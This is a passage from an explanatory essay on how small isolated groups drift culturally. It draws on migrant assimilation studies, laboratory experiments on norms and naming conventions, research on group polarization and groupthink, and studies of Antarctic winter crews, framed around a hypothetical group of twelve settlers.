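Mesoudi compared his results with real differences between groups. Besides the 0.08 for survey items, he cited 0.09 for a folktale and 0.008 to 0.612 for various attitudes, and he chose 0.1 as a reasonable benchmark. Conformity much weaker than a = 0.5 can maintain a difference of that size at realistic contact rates.

Some groups stay different despite living next to each other. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* covers four ethnic groups of herders in northern Kenya who use neighbouring pastures and wells. On 49 norms, F_ST was 0.087 to 0.215 between the ethnic groups, but only 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territories within one ethnic group. Clan members have to marry outside their clan, so people are always moving between clans, which fits the island model. But clans in the same ethnic group also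 share a language and history, so marriage may not be the reason they are similar. Across all the groups, F_ST was strongly correlated with distance (0.93).

Direct evidence on newcomers comes from studies of immigrants and their descendants. Mesoudi's review of these found that first-generation migrants rarely adopt all the values of their new country, and that each generation often moves about 50% of the way towards them. Second-generation British Bangladeshis were about halfway between their parents and other Britons in collectivism, but had hardly moved from their parents in religiosity or contact with family. In a study of four generations in the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had shifted at least halfway by the second generation and 23 by the fourth.

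Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov report in *Culture* that deep religious values, political orientation and some family and moral values of European immigrants to the United States converge very slowly. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution and premarital sex converge faster, as do religious practices such as churchgoing.

Change within one lifetime is even slower. *Migrant and Non-migrant Views on Immigration in Europe* found that first-generation immigrants' opinions on immigration differed reliably from those of recent arrivals only after 11 or more years in the country, and on some questions not even then. In *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation*, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) found that immigrants' values came closer to those of natives over time, based on answers from about 262,000 people in 27 European countries. They note that their measure can't show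 whether immigrants moved towards natives or natives moved towards immigrants.

The comparison between these studies and Mesoudi's model is very loose, as he says. A shift of 50% per generation is an outcome for a whole population, whereas the model's parameter *a* describes how one person responds to a handful of others, and nobody has measured that in migrants. It isn't established that migrants conform to the majority. They might instead copy teachers, celebrities, or whatever behavior seems most beneficial.

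Still, the migrants give a rough upper limit on how much contact can change an adult's values. They live and work in the new society and send their children to its schools, yet many of their values shift only partway toward its norms. Hearing from home once a month will presumably change twelve settlers' values less. Likewise, someone who joins the settlers from home will pick up their slang within weeks but may keep their own views on religion or family for decades. Newcomers could therefore do more to keep the group's values from diverging than its vocabulary.

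### Newcomers, visitors, letters and broadcasts

In the formulas, m measures how often a settler ends up using a variant that came from outside, not how many ships call or letters arrive. A visitor who talks to all twelve settlers but persuades none of them doesn't increase m.

Few models distinguish the movement of people from the movement of ideas. *Group structured populations and migration*, a chapter in a simulation textbook, has one setting for the chance that a person moves permanently to another group, taking their habit along, and another for how readily people copy members of other groups without moving. With both at zero, each group drifts on its own. Raising either one makes the groups change together, and at the maximum they behave like a single population. Under random copying, then, messages from outside can keep a group from diverging just as migrants can, provided that somebody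 adopts what the messages contain.

Conformity should make newcomers affect a group differently from letters or broadcasts, although none of these models covers letters or broadcasts. The others see a newcomer every day, so in a group of twelve, one newcomer is a twelfth of the people who count towards the majority on every subject, and three are a quarter. A letter-writer may not count towards the majority at all. But a newcomer who adopts the local ways no longer brings in anything from home, and *Cultural commons and cultural evolution* (2010) says human migrants often do adopt them. A correspondent at home can't be converted by people they never meet. A broadcast reaches everybody at once, which gives the settlers something in common with each other and with people at home. That probably works well for words and news, but it seems less likely to work for a norm, which depends on what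 the people nearby will punish.

The contact rate, m, also depends on the length of a round. If the post comes once a month and the settlers reconsider their slang once a month, a letter arrives in every round. If they reconsider it every week, a letter arrives in only about one round in four, so m is about a quarter as large.

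## Laboratory experiments on arbitrary norms

Nobody counts how often members of a real settlement reconsider a word or a habit, so we don't know how many rounds of copying it goes through in a year. In a laboratory, researchers can count every exchange. They can also choose a task with no right answer, so that any agreement must come from the group, and then see how long the agreement lasts.

In the 1930s, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran experiments using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. He asked people how far the light had moved. They had nothing to check their answers against, so when they answered aloud in a group, they relied on each other and their estimates settled within a common range. Psychologists call that range a norm, although nobody enforces it and it is closer to a convention. People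 are harder to sway when they can see the answer for themselves. MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, point to Solomon Asch's experiments on comparing the lengths of lines. The experimenters' stooges all gave the same wrong answer, but only about 37% of the real participants' judgements showed their influence.

### Replacing a group one member at a time

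In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the same illusion to test whether a group can hand down a norm after the people who started it have left. Some of the original members were collaborators of the experimenters who posed as participants and called out answers agreed in advance. After each block of judgements, a newcomer replaced one collaborator. Once all the collaborators had gone, the experimenters replaced the real participants in the same way. They called each replacement a generation, so a group of four takes four generations to change completely.

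As MacNeil and Sherif describe it, the strongest version had three plants in a group of four. The plants said 15 or 16 inches, whereas people left to themselves said about 4. Estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought the strongest one might create a tradition that would never weaken. Extra plants made no clear difference. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) reports that the exaggeration outlasted the last plant by several replacements. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline to each newcomer guessing a little lower than the people they were learning from.

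Drift alone would not produce this pattern, because random copying leaves the average across groups unchanged. Here, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, towards what they would have said on their own.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too far-fetched to last. They repeated the experiment with male high-school students aged 16 to 19. Each member of a group of four made 30 judgements per generation. In some groups the plants' answers ranged from 9 to 15 inches and centred on 12. In others they ranged from 15 to 21 and centred on 18. Groups without plants averaged between 3.8 and 6 inches over eight generations. The table starts with the first generation that contained no plants.

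| Generation without plants | 12-inch norm: average estimate | Estimates within 9–15 inches | 18-inch norm: average estimate | Estimates within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

The more extreme norm decayed much faster. Counting from the first row, the gap between the groups' estimates and the natural average of about 4.75 inches halved after about two replacements in the 18-inch groups and about six in the 12-inch groups. The 12-inch norm was still fairly strong in the fourth generation. By then, if the longest-serving member always left first, no one in the group had ever met a confederate.

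MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups per condition, so these rates are rough. They attributed the quick collapse in Jacobs and Campbell's study to the planted norm's narrow range, only one inch. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, since all the norms in their own experiment were equally wide. They also put the light twice as far away as Jacobs and Campbell did.

MacNeil and Sherif also describe a similar experiment from 1971, in which Weick and Gilfillan used a game. Three men each chose a number from 0 to 10 without communicating, and the numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned each group an easy or a complicated procedure, explained it to every newcomer, and ran the game for 11 generations. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to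 the end, although others would have been just as easy.

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary if it is far from what the group would settle on under its present conditions, and such norms tend to decay. A convention is arbitrary in a different sense, because other choices would work equally well, and that is no reason to abandon it. MacNeil and Sherif give examples of a custom that faded and one that lasted. Enlisted men in the United States Army used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but the custom had almost disappeared after a year of the Second World War, when large numbers of civilians had joined. English spelling is also awkward, but it has survived for centuries, presumably because a person who spells differently looks ignorant. The twelve settlers would probably drop a rule within a few changes of membership if it had become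 a nuisance, but might keep a harmless one for much longer.

As MacNeil and Sherif describe these experiments, none tested a planted norm in a group whose members stayed the same. By the eighth generation, each seat in MacNeil and Sherif's groups had produced 240 judgements since the last plant left. The norm might have faded over that many judgements even without newcomers, so the experiments can't separate the effect of replacing people from that of time spent on the task.

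### Traditions that pay

Baum and colleagues gave 278 students at the University of California, Davis, a financial reason to care which tradition they followed. Every 12 minutes, the longest-serving member of a group of four left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations. The group repeatedly had to agree whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. Solving a red anagram earned each member 10 cents, while a blue one earned 25 cents but made the group wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session.

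An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red anagrams paid about 10 cents per minute. Blue ones paid about 6 cents per minute with a three-minute wait, 8 cents with a two-minute wait and 12.5 cents with a one-minute wait. With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, even though blue had looked attractive at first. With the one-minute wait, the groups leaned only weakly towards blue and kept changing their minds.

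Separate groups therefore ended up most alike when one choice was clearly better. When the payoffs were close, their habits varied more, roughly as expected from drift. However, some anagrams took several minutes to solve, which made it hard for a group to learn which colour paid more. In early trials of the experiment, two groups with a two-minute wait became stuck on blue, the worse option. The experimenter made them choose red a few times, but they went straight back to blue.

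Members began explaining the rules to newcomers almost immediately, and did so in every generation. Most of what they said was accurate, but about 10% of the rules in sessions with longer waits were false, such as a claim that the wait lasted five minutes. In sessions with a one-minute wait, 4% were false. Baum and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have made newcomers go along with the group sooner, though they didn't record whether any newcomers resisted.

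Some groups were quiet until a talkative person happened to join, and stayed sociable after that person left. Groups often switched colours during or just after discussing strategy, and not always to the better one.

### How a group agrees on a name

Later experiments kept the same people together and studied how they came to share a convention. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, the program paired the players at random, and both typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. The players didn't know how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

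Whether a group settled on one name depended on who could meet whom. In some groups of 24, each player could meet only four others. These groups quickly formed clusters that agreed on a name, and in some of them half the pairs matched as early as round 4. But the competing clusters then kept any one name from spreading to the whole group. After 25 rounds, fewer than 75% of pairs were matching, and on average only about a third of the players used the most popular name. In groups where anyone could meet anyone, pairs matched less often at first, but more than 60% of the players were using the same name by round 12, and everybody was by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 behaved in the same way, and a single group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24.

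Under random copying, a group of 24 that starts with 24 different names would need about 46 rounds to agree on one, and a group of 96 would need about 190. The players were much faster, and group size hardly affected them, because they weren't copying at random. They were trying to guess what the next partner would say, and the best guess is whatever most people have said recently. That is a strong form of conformity. (Researchers have since had language models play the same naming game, which a later section describes.)

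Twelve settlers in one hut are like the experimental groups in which anyone could meet anyone. They should be able to agree on a name for a new piece of equipment after about twenty exchanges each, which might take an evening.

### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues used a similar game to study how an established convention changes. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and waited until each group had settled on a name. Stooges in the group then began using a different name and never gave it up. Players earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. Trials lasted 45 rounds on average.

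In five groups, the stooges made up less than 25% of the members. On average, only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name in the final round, and most of those who had tried it had gone back to the old one. In the other five groups, the stooges made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more stooge than the group that didn't.

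Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use the name they have seen most often in their last few exchanges. With a memory of 12 exchanges, the model correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. In simulations of large populations, the tipping point was about 24%. It rises with the length of memory, from above 10% when people remember four exchanges to about 40% when they remember a hundred. It falls below 10% if people like the new option twice as much as the old one.

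Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021), which generalises an earlier model, suggests that much smaller minorities may be enough to change a convention.

In a group of twelve, the 25% threshold would be three people. That is a rough guide at best, because Centola and colleagues simulated no population smaller than 20, and chance has more effect in smaller groups. Their stooges also had no reason to give in, whereas a settler who insisted on an unpopular word would put up with confusion and teasing, and might stop after a week.

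In the groups with few stooges, people who strayed from the established name usually came back to it, because straying cost them money. Under random copying, the name's popularity would have kept drifting. Where people need to match each other, chance may decide which convention they adopt at the start, but it is unlikely to change it afterwards.

### Why small groups end up further apart

Early on, chance matters more in smaller groups. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021), 1,480 people played a labelling game in pairs or in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50. The game used a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, so there were no natural boundaries between categories. In each round, one player saw three shapes and typed a label of up to six characters to help a partner pick out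 one of them. Everyone played at least 100 rounds.

Separate pairs developed very different vocabularies, sharing only 6% of their labels. Separate groups of 24 shared 35%, and groups of 50 shared 50%. The larger groups' vocabularies were more alike because many people independently thought of the same few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny". In a group of 50, several players would introduce "crab", which gave it enough support to spread. In a pair, a rare label had about as good a chance of being adopted as a common one, and "crab" often failed even when someone suggested it. When pairs played more than 125 rounds, their vocabularies didn't become any more alike, and the differences became more entrenched.

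Guilbeault and colleagues then checked whether "crab" won because it was a better description. In six groups of 24, they had 37% of the members use "sumo" for the same shapes, and "sumo" won in all six.

These findings qualify the earlier result that, under random copying, a small group becomes uniform but ends up, on average, no further from the home community's conventions than it was at the start. When people try to match each other, a large group will fairly reliably choose whatever would be most common in any other large group, while a small group often chooses something unusual. This applies mainly to things that settlers have to name or organise for the first time, because they bring shared conventions for everything else.

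Small groups that invent a whole language also differ from each other. *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) compared groups of four and eight people who had to communicate in made-up languages. The larger groups developed more systematic languages, with more regular links between forms and meanings. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics reported in *Community size matters when people create a new language* that the small groups varied a lot. Some were very successful, while others never developed a systematic grammar.

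One likely reason is that large communities have harder communication problems. According to *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* (2025), news takes longer to reach everyone in them, people vary more in how they express themselves, and they more often meet strangers with different knowledge and expectations. A group of twelve has none of these problems, so its members could get by with irregular forms and half-finished sentences that an outsider wouldn't understand.

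### A few hours among strangers

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* acknowledges that laboratory groups can be unrealistic. Baum and colleagues' sessions lasted two to three hours, and Guilbeault and colleagues' lasted one hour. MacNeil and Sherif made sure that none of their participants knew each other beforehand. Participants did not have to live with what the group had agreed after the session ended.

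Players also gave up very little in these tasks. They had no earlier name for the stranger's face to replace, and failing to match other players cost them a few cents. The twenty rounds a group takes to agree on a name are therefore a better guide to how fast settlers fill a gap in their vocabulary than to how fast they abandon a habit they grew up with.

MacNeil and Sherif made a similar point about their own study. They thought attitudes to politics and religion differed from guesses about a light because people are much more involved in them. Such attitudes can last for generations, even when they no longer suit the circumstances. MacNeil and Sherif wanted researchers to extend the experiments to matters people care about, and they admired Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College, a new college steeped in the politics of the New Deal. Newcomb recorded how students' norms and values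 changed there, then followed the same people for more than 20 years to see whether the changes lasted.

Unlike the laboratory groups, real groups can also shame, reward or expel people, which might make a norm much more durable than any planted estimate. They can also replace most of their members at once, as some expeditions do, whereas in the replacement experiments somebody from the old group was always there to teach the newcomer. Apart from Baum and colleagues' students, the participants hardly talked. They called out distances, chose numbers or typed names, so we can learn little from these experiments about how an evening of arguing affects people's opinions.

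## Group polarization and groupthink

When people who lean the same way on an issue discuss it, they usually end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization, a name that can wrongly suggest the group splits in two.

Suppose the twelve settlers each rate a proposal to pool their private belongings, from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), with 5 as neutral. Two answer 5, four answer 6, four answer 7 and two answer 8, so the average is 6.5. Under group polarization, discussion might leave six of them at 7 and six at 8, for an average of 7.5, whereas simple convergence would leave them all near 6.5. If the average had started at 3.5, polarization might have lowered it to 2.5.

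Random copying would have left the expected average at 6.5. Polarization pushes opinions in one direction, so it can move the settlers' average a full point away from the average at home even if both started in the same place. It can also amplify chance differences in who is picked. If opinions at home average exactly 5, which is neutral, with a standard deviation of 2, the average of twelve people picked at random will be more than half a point from neutral about 39% of the time. Discussion then pushes the team further in whichever direction it happened to lean.

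### From risky advice to political opinions

Research on group polarization began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Participants advised imaginary people on risky choices. In a typical case, an engineer with a modest salary and a job for life gets an offer from a new company that would pay more and might give him a share in the business, but might not survive. Each participant chose the lowest odds of the company succeeding at which the engineer should accept. After group discussion, people accepted considerably lower odds than they had chosen alone. In some later studies, participants answered again in private two to six weeks after the discussion, and the shift remained.

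Psychologists were surprised to find that groups made riskier decisions than their members did alone, since earlier research on conformity had suggested that groups pull their members towards a moderate average. For some years they called this the "risky shift". Then they found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious, which, as Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* explains, disproved the idea that groups always become riskier. In 1972, Myers and Arenson showed that groups move further in the direction their members already lean.

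Group polarization also affects judgments that don't involve risk. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they disliked. After the discussions, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Similarly, mock juries inclined to award low damages become more lenient after deliberating, and those inclined to award high damages become harsher. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) reported in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies had found polarization in groups whose members leaned the same way.

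*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the two cities grew significantly. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that these changes appeared even in opinions people gave anonymously, which suggests that they weren't just posturing for the group.

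The Colorado groups discussed topics they knew and cared about, unlike the participants in the experiments on conventions, who named a stranger's face. But the sample was small, with 63 people from one American state, and they talked for a day at most.

### Why groups shift, and why in that direction

One explanation is that the arguments people hear are lopsided. For example, if there are seven arguments for pooling belongings and three against, a settler who knows three of them will typically know two for and one against, and so lean mildly towards pooling. As the settlers talk, they share their arguments until everybody knows all ten. If opinion depends on the margin between the two sides, support for pooling grows, because the margin has risen from one argument to four. People also tend to bring up arguments for their own side, which makes the discussion more lopsided than the full set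 of arguments.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as a little better than average on whatever their group admires. A settler who rates pooling at 7 may feel generous until learning that most of the others also chose 7, and then move to 8 to stay above average. When everybody does this, the average goes up. The group shifts in the direction it already leans because members infer from that lean what counts as admirable.

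The explanations predict different outcomes for a group that starts out evenly divided. Comparison should push the halves apart as members try to outdo others on their own side, while hearing new arguments from the other half should bring them together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates. The halves converged substantially, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small in comparison. They converged less on popular topics, as expected if people had already heard most of the arguments about them.

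In 1986, Daniel Isenberg pooled the results of earlier studies and concluded that persuasive arguments and social comparison both contribute to polarization, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient, which is probably too strong. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people polarized after merely seeing how others had answered, with no discussion and so no new arguments.

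In a third account, the direction of the shift depends on who the outsiders are, which matters for an isolated group. Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested this in 1990. Groups that compared themselves with a more reckless group became more cautious, groups that compared themselves with a more cautious one became more reckless, and groups in the middle didn't polarize. If settlers come to think of people at home as wasteful, they may take more and more pride in being frugal, even if they were only slightly more frugal than average when they left.

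### Does a group that keeps talking keep moving?

Nearly all of these experiments measured the effect of one discussion. A small group living together may return to the same subjects every week for years, and the two main explanations predict different outcomes for such a group.

If hearing new arguments is what shifts opinions, the shift should stop when the group runs out of them. In the example with ten arguments, each one has about a 99% chance of being known to at least one of the twelve settlers, so the group could hear nearly all of them in a few long evenings. After that, opinions would change only when somebody thought of a new argument or heard one from outside.

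Social comparison could keep shifting opinions for longer. If each discussion moved everyone half a point beyond the current average, the settlers would go from 6.5 to the end of the scale in seven discussions. But part of the effect comes from people discovering that others share their opinion more than they had thought, and people who have lived together for months have little of this left to discover.

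Brauer and colleagues found that stating an opinion repeatedly also made it more extreme, a process that doesn't depend on learning anything from other people. In their first study, 35 groups of four students discussed political issues such as taxes and national health care, in pairs, for a minute at a time. A fixed schedule determined how often each student stated an opinion on an issue (from zero to six times) and, separately, how often they heard somebody else's. Repetition had a stronger effect in groups whose members took up each other's arguments, and a second study confirmed this by telling some groups to do so and others to avoid it. The researchers think each repetition draws a person's attention to whatever fits their overall judgement and away from what doesn't.

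Twelve people living in a hut will repeat their views far more than six times, and they will certainly borrow each other's arguments. But a single session is not enough to tell whether stating a view sixty times has any more effect than stating it six times.

The little evidence on longer periods suggests that the shift comes early and then levels off. Groups polarize less when they are well established or know the problem well. In 2002, Taylor and MacDonald followed online discussions for two weeks, found less polarization than they had expected, and suggested that polarization may be a short-term effect. However, their participants weren't living together, and the study was still far shorter than two years.

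A reasonable guess is that a small group makes a modest shift on each issue soon after it comes up, and then mostly stays there. These shifts could still add up to a lot of divergence, because isolated groups face new questions about food, chores, privacy and who is in charge. Some closed groups seem to become more extreme for years, but they usually have a dominant leader, so mutual discussion may not be the reason.

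### Discussions that don't polarize

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time and good information. Fishkin, Robert Luskin and their colleagues have run such polls in many countries. They invite a random sample of the population and assign participants at random to small groups. Everyone receives a balanced briefing in advance. Moderators guide the discussions lightly, and between sessions participants question panels of experts. The organizers don't ask the groups to agree, and they discourage votes and shows of hands. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

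Twenty-one of these polls, on subjects from foreign policy to health care, provide 372 small groups with an average of about 15 members. Counting each group once for each issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of these cases. On the settlers' scale from 0 to 10, the average shift was about a fifth of a point towards neutral. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. Groups did not tend to move towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

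A typical participant's answer moved by about two points on the same scale, but these movements didn't reliably go in the direction that polarization predicts.

The people who analysed these polls also developed the method, so studies of deliberation by other researchers are useful. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, devised a way to measure persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomized experiment. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss some of these changes. For example, if half of a group moves up a point and the other half moves down one, the average stays the same.

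Because all deliberative polls combine the same features, they can't show which one prevents polarization. The mixture of opinions is a strong candidate, given how far the evenly divided students converged. The idea is old. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) begins with Alexander Hamilton's remark that quarrels between parties in a legislature often check the excesses of the majority. The absence of a joint decision may also matter, since members of a group that has to agree have a reason to go along with whatever opinion is gaining ground.

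Our twelve settlers would have almost none of these protections. Whoever selected them probably preferred people who would get along, which tends to mean people who think alike. They would constantly have to make joint decisions, and in a group that small everyone would know who voted for what. They could still get new arguments from outside by letter, as participants in a deliberative poll do from the briefing.

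### Groupthink

Unlike polarization, which describes how a group's opinions shift, groupthink is a theory about how well a group makes decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can want harmony so much that they stop examining their choices. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, put pressure on anyone who objects, and end up with a consensus that few of them would have reached alone. Janis thought this was most likely when the group was under stress, cut off from outside opinion, and had a leader who made their preference plain.

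Janis based his theory of groupthink on case studies of American foreign policy. The best known is the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers approved a badly flawed plan to invade Cuba although several privately doubted it. He also examined the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he considered examples of good decision-making. The missile crisis is an especially useful comparison because it involved many of the same people as the Bay of Pigs, only 18 months later.

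A weakness of this method is that people who know a decision ended in disaster can easily find suppressed doubts in the records, but people rarely look for them when a decision turned out well. Close-knit groups may make good decisions just as often. Aldag and Fuller made this criticism in a 1993 review, which found that most of the support for groupthink came from retrospective accounts of fiascos and that experiments had supported only parts of the theory. They considered groupthink theory too deterministic and proposed a more general model of how groups solve problems. Esser's 1998 review of 25 years of research also found mixed laboratory results, with especially weak support for cohesiveness, which Janis had treated as the main precondition.

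That may be partly because researchers can tell a few students that they are likely to get on well, but can't reproduce the loyalty of people who have worked together for years. A settler who disagrees has to live with the other eleven until the next ship arrives, which is a good reason to keep quiet whether or not Janis was right about cohesiveness.

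## Antarctic winter crews, on the ice and after their return

During a winter-over at an Antarctic research station, a crew lives at close quarters for months while nobody can arrive or leave, which makes these crews a good real-life counterpart to the twelve settlers. At Concordia, a French and Italian station high on the polar plateau, 12 to 15 people are isolated from mid-February to mid-November, 560 km from their nearest neighbours. The American station at the South Pole is isolated from February to October and had 20 to 30 winterers a year in the early 1990s. McMurdo, the main American base on the coast, has about 200 people in winter, which makes it more like a village.

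Winter crews have limited contact with the outside world. Concordia has a limited internet connection. At American stations, midwinter airdrops brought mail and supplies, bad weather sometimes interrupted communications, and crews often misread the messages they received. In terms of the contact models, crews keep receiving outside ideas through the winter but no new members.

### One network or three cliques

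Crews in almost identical conditions can develop very differently. For *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, Johnson, Palinkas and Boster followed three South Pole crews through separate winters. They collected monthly data on how much the members interacted and who filled informal roles such as peacemaker, social director or clown.

One crew stayed a single network all winter. *On the Ice*, Palinkas's summary of four decades of research on Antarctic crews, describes a core of 16 members, five others close to it and six who were independent. Another crew was loosely united but had recognisable subgroups. The third crew split into three cliques of five, known as "Bar", "Library" and "Biomed" after the places where they spent their free time, and six people belonged to none of them. Most of the Bar group were tradespeople, such as carpenters and plumbers,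 and most of the Library group were scientists.

The crew that split had been the most united of the three at the start of the winter. One person organised its dinners and parties, but withdrew from social life around midwinter because of harassment, mainly by one other crew member. Nobody took over, and the crew began to break up at about the same time. The crew that stayed together had three people organising social events, so it could have coped with losing one. It also had a popular clown, a tradesman who got on well with the scientists.

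By the end of the winter, everyone in the united crew named the station manager as the person who really led the work. The divided crew had agreed on the manager at first, but by the end the manager was one of three people with moderate support. Morale started at similar levels in all three crews. In the united crew it began to recover in August, when the sun came back. In the divided crew it fell much further and improved only as the station was about to reopen.

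Johnson and colleagues plausibly conclude that informal roles hold a crew together, but people who get on well also find it easier to agree on who their leaders are, and with only three crews, other differences between them could explain the result. A crew also has to accept the person in a role. Palinkas describes a 19-year-old technician at the South Pole who was proud of being the station clown, but his colleagues thought him lazy and immature, and by midwinter they were shunning him. He responded with more practical jokes, which made matters worse.

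Cliques matter for drift because each member is likely to copy fewer people. If the members of a clique of five copied only one another, they would lose half of their variety in about three rounds of copying, compared with about 14 for a united crew of 21. If one party organiser withdrew, drift could therefore become several times faster, at least in habits that people pick up in their free time. As with the communities on Rapa Nui, though, the crew as a whole might keep more variety than any one clique.

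### Twelve people at Concordia

Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed record of a winter crew in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*. They studied twelve people during a ten-month stay at Concordia. For two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, crew members wore small sensors that recorded when they were close to each other, then answered questionnaires about those two weeks.

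Loneliness and conflict increased over the winter, while the crew's sense of cohesion and their ratings of their own performance fell. They also became more suspicious. On a questionnaire about whether other people were watching them or gossiping about them, scored from 16 to 80, the average rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6. That rise is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, though a model using all four periods also showed an upward trend. One person's answers were in the range that clinicians consider severe, but the rise remained when the researchers excluded that person.

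Crew members reported more conflict and suspicion during periods when they spent more time near others. The researchers suggest that close confinement, and not just isolation, may strain people. The sensors couldn't distinguish an argument from a friendly chat, and lonely people may have sought out company that didn't help.

The French and Italian crew members increasingly spent their time with people of their own nationality, and the division was most pronounced in month 9. Like the split between scientists and tradespeople at the South Pole, it followed a difference that existed before the crew arrived. Settlers who share a language and a profession might avoid the most obvious divisions, though they could develop others.

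Cantisani and colleagues point out that they studied a single crew and that others may develop differently. Palinkas describes crews forming cliques and later reuniting, especially in emergencies and when their replacements arrive. Neither the divided South Pole crew nor the Concordia crew had reunited by the last measurement.

These studies also suggest that the earlier estimate of 24,000 conversations a year among twelve people may be too high. At Concordia, about 40% of daily sensor records showed no contact with anyone. In some of these cases, people had taken their sensors off, sometimes because they wanted to be alone. At McMurdo, people spent as much as 60% of their leisure time alone in their rooms. South Pole crews also asked each other for advice less often as the winter went on. If drift depends on conversation, it may be slower late in the winter than at the start.

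### Mood and the third quarter

Frederick Cook, the doctor on the first expedition to spend a winter in Antarctica, the *Belgica* expedition of 1898–99, described low mood and the other symptoms that researchers now call winter-over syndrome. In interviews with McMurdo's 1989 crew, about 64% reported trouble sleeping, 62% had felt depressed, 52% had difficulty with concentration or memory, and 48% were more irritable than usual. Most cases are mild. About 5% of winterers meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, which is no more than in the general population, although psychiatrists screen the crews beforehand.

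Winter crews at Concordia seem to get through the darkest months partly by making less effort. According to the University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds*, researchers tracked sleep, emotions and ways of coping there over two winters. Every coping strategy they measured declined in midwinter and returned after the dark period, as did sleep and positive emotions. The researchers had expected people to do less problem-solving in midwinter but to rely more on passive responses such as denial. They suggest that saving energy makes sense when people can't change their situation but know it will improve.

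The third-quarter phenomenon, which Bechtel and Berning proposed in 1991, is more disputed. They suggested that people feel worse just after the midpoint of a mission, however long it is, because they realise that they have as much time left as they have already spent. Palinkas found that mood at the South Pole from 1991 to 1994 was worse in the second half of the winter than in the first, and took this as evidence for the idea. But mood stayed about equally bad until the end, whereas a third-quarter slump should lift in the fourth quarter. In the same paper, he describes earlier observations of nearly the opposite pattern, with symptoms peaking at midwinter, easing in the third quarter and increasing again at the end.

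Le Roy, Martin-Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *The right stuff*, followed 17 people through a year at Dumont d'Urville, a French station in Antarctica. They report signs of strain in the last quarter, although their conclusion refers to the third quarter. They also say earlier findings are inconsistent on when such syndromes appear and how often.

Among 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, symptoms worsened from early to late winter in 63% but improved in 28%, a difference that an average can hide.

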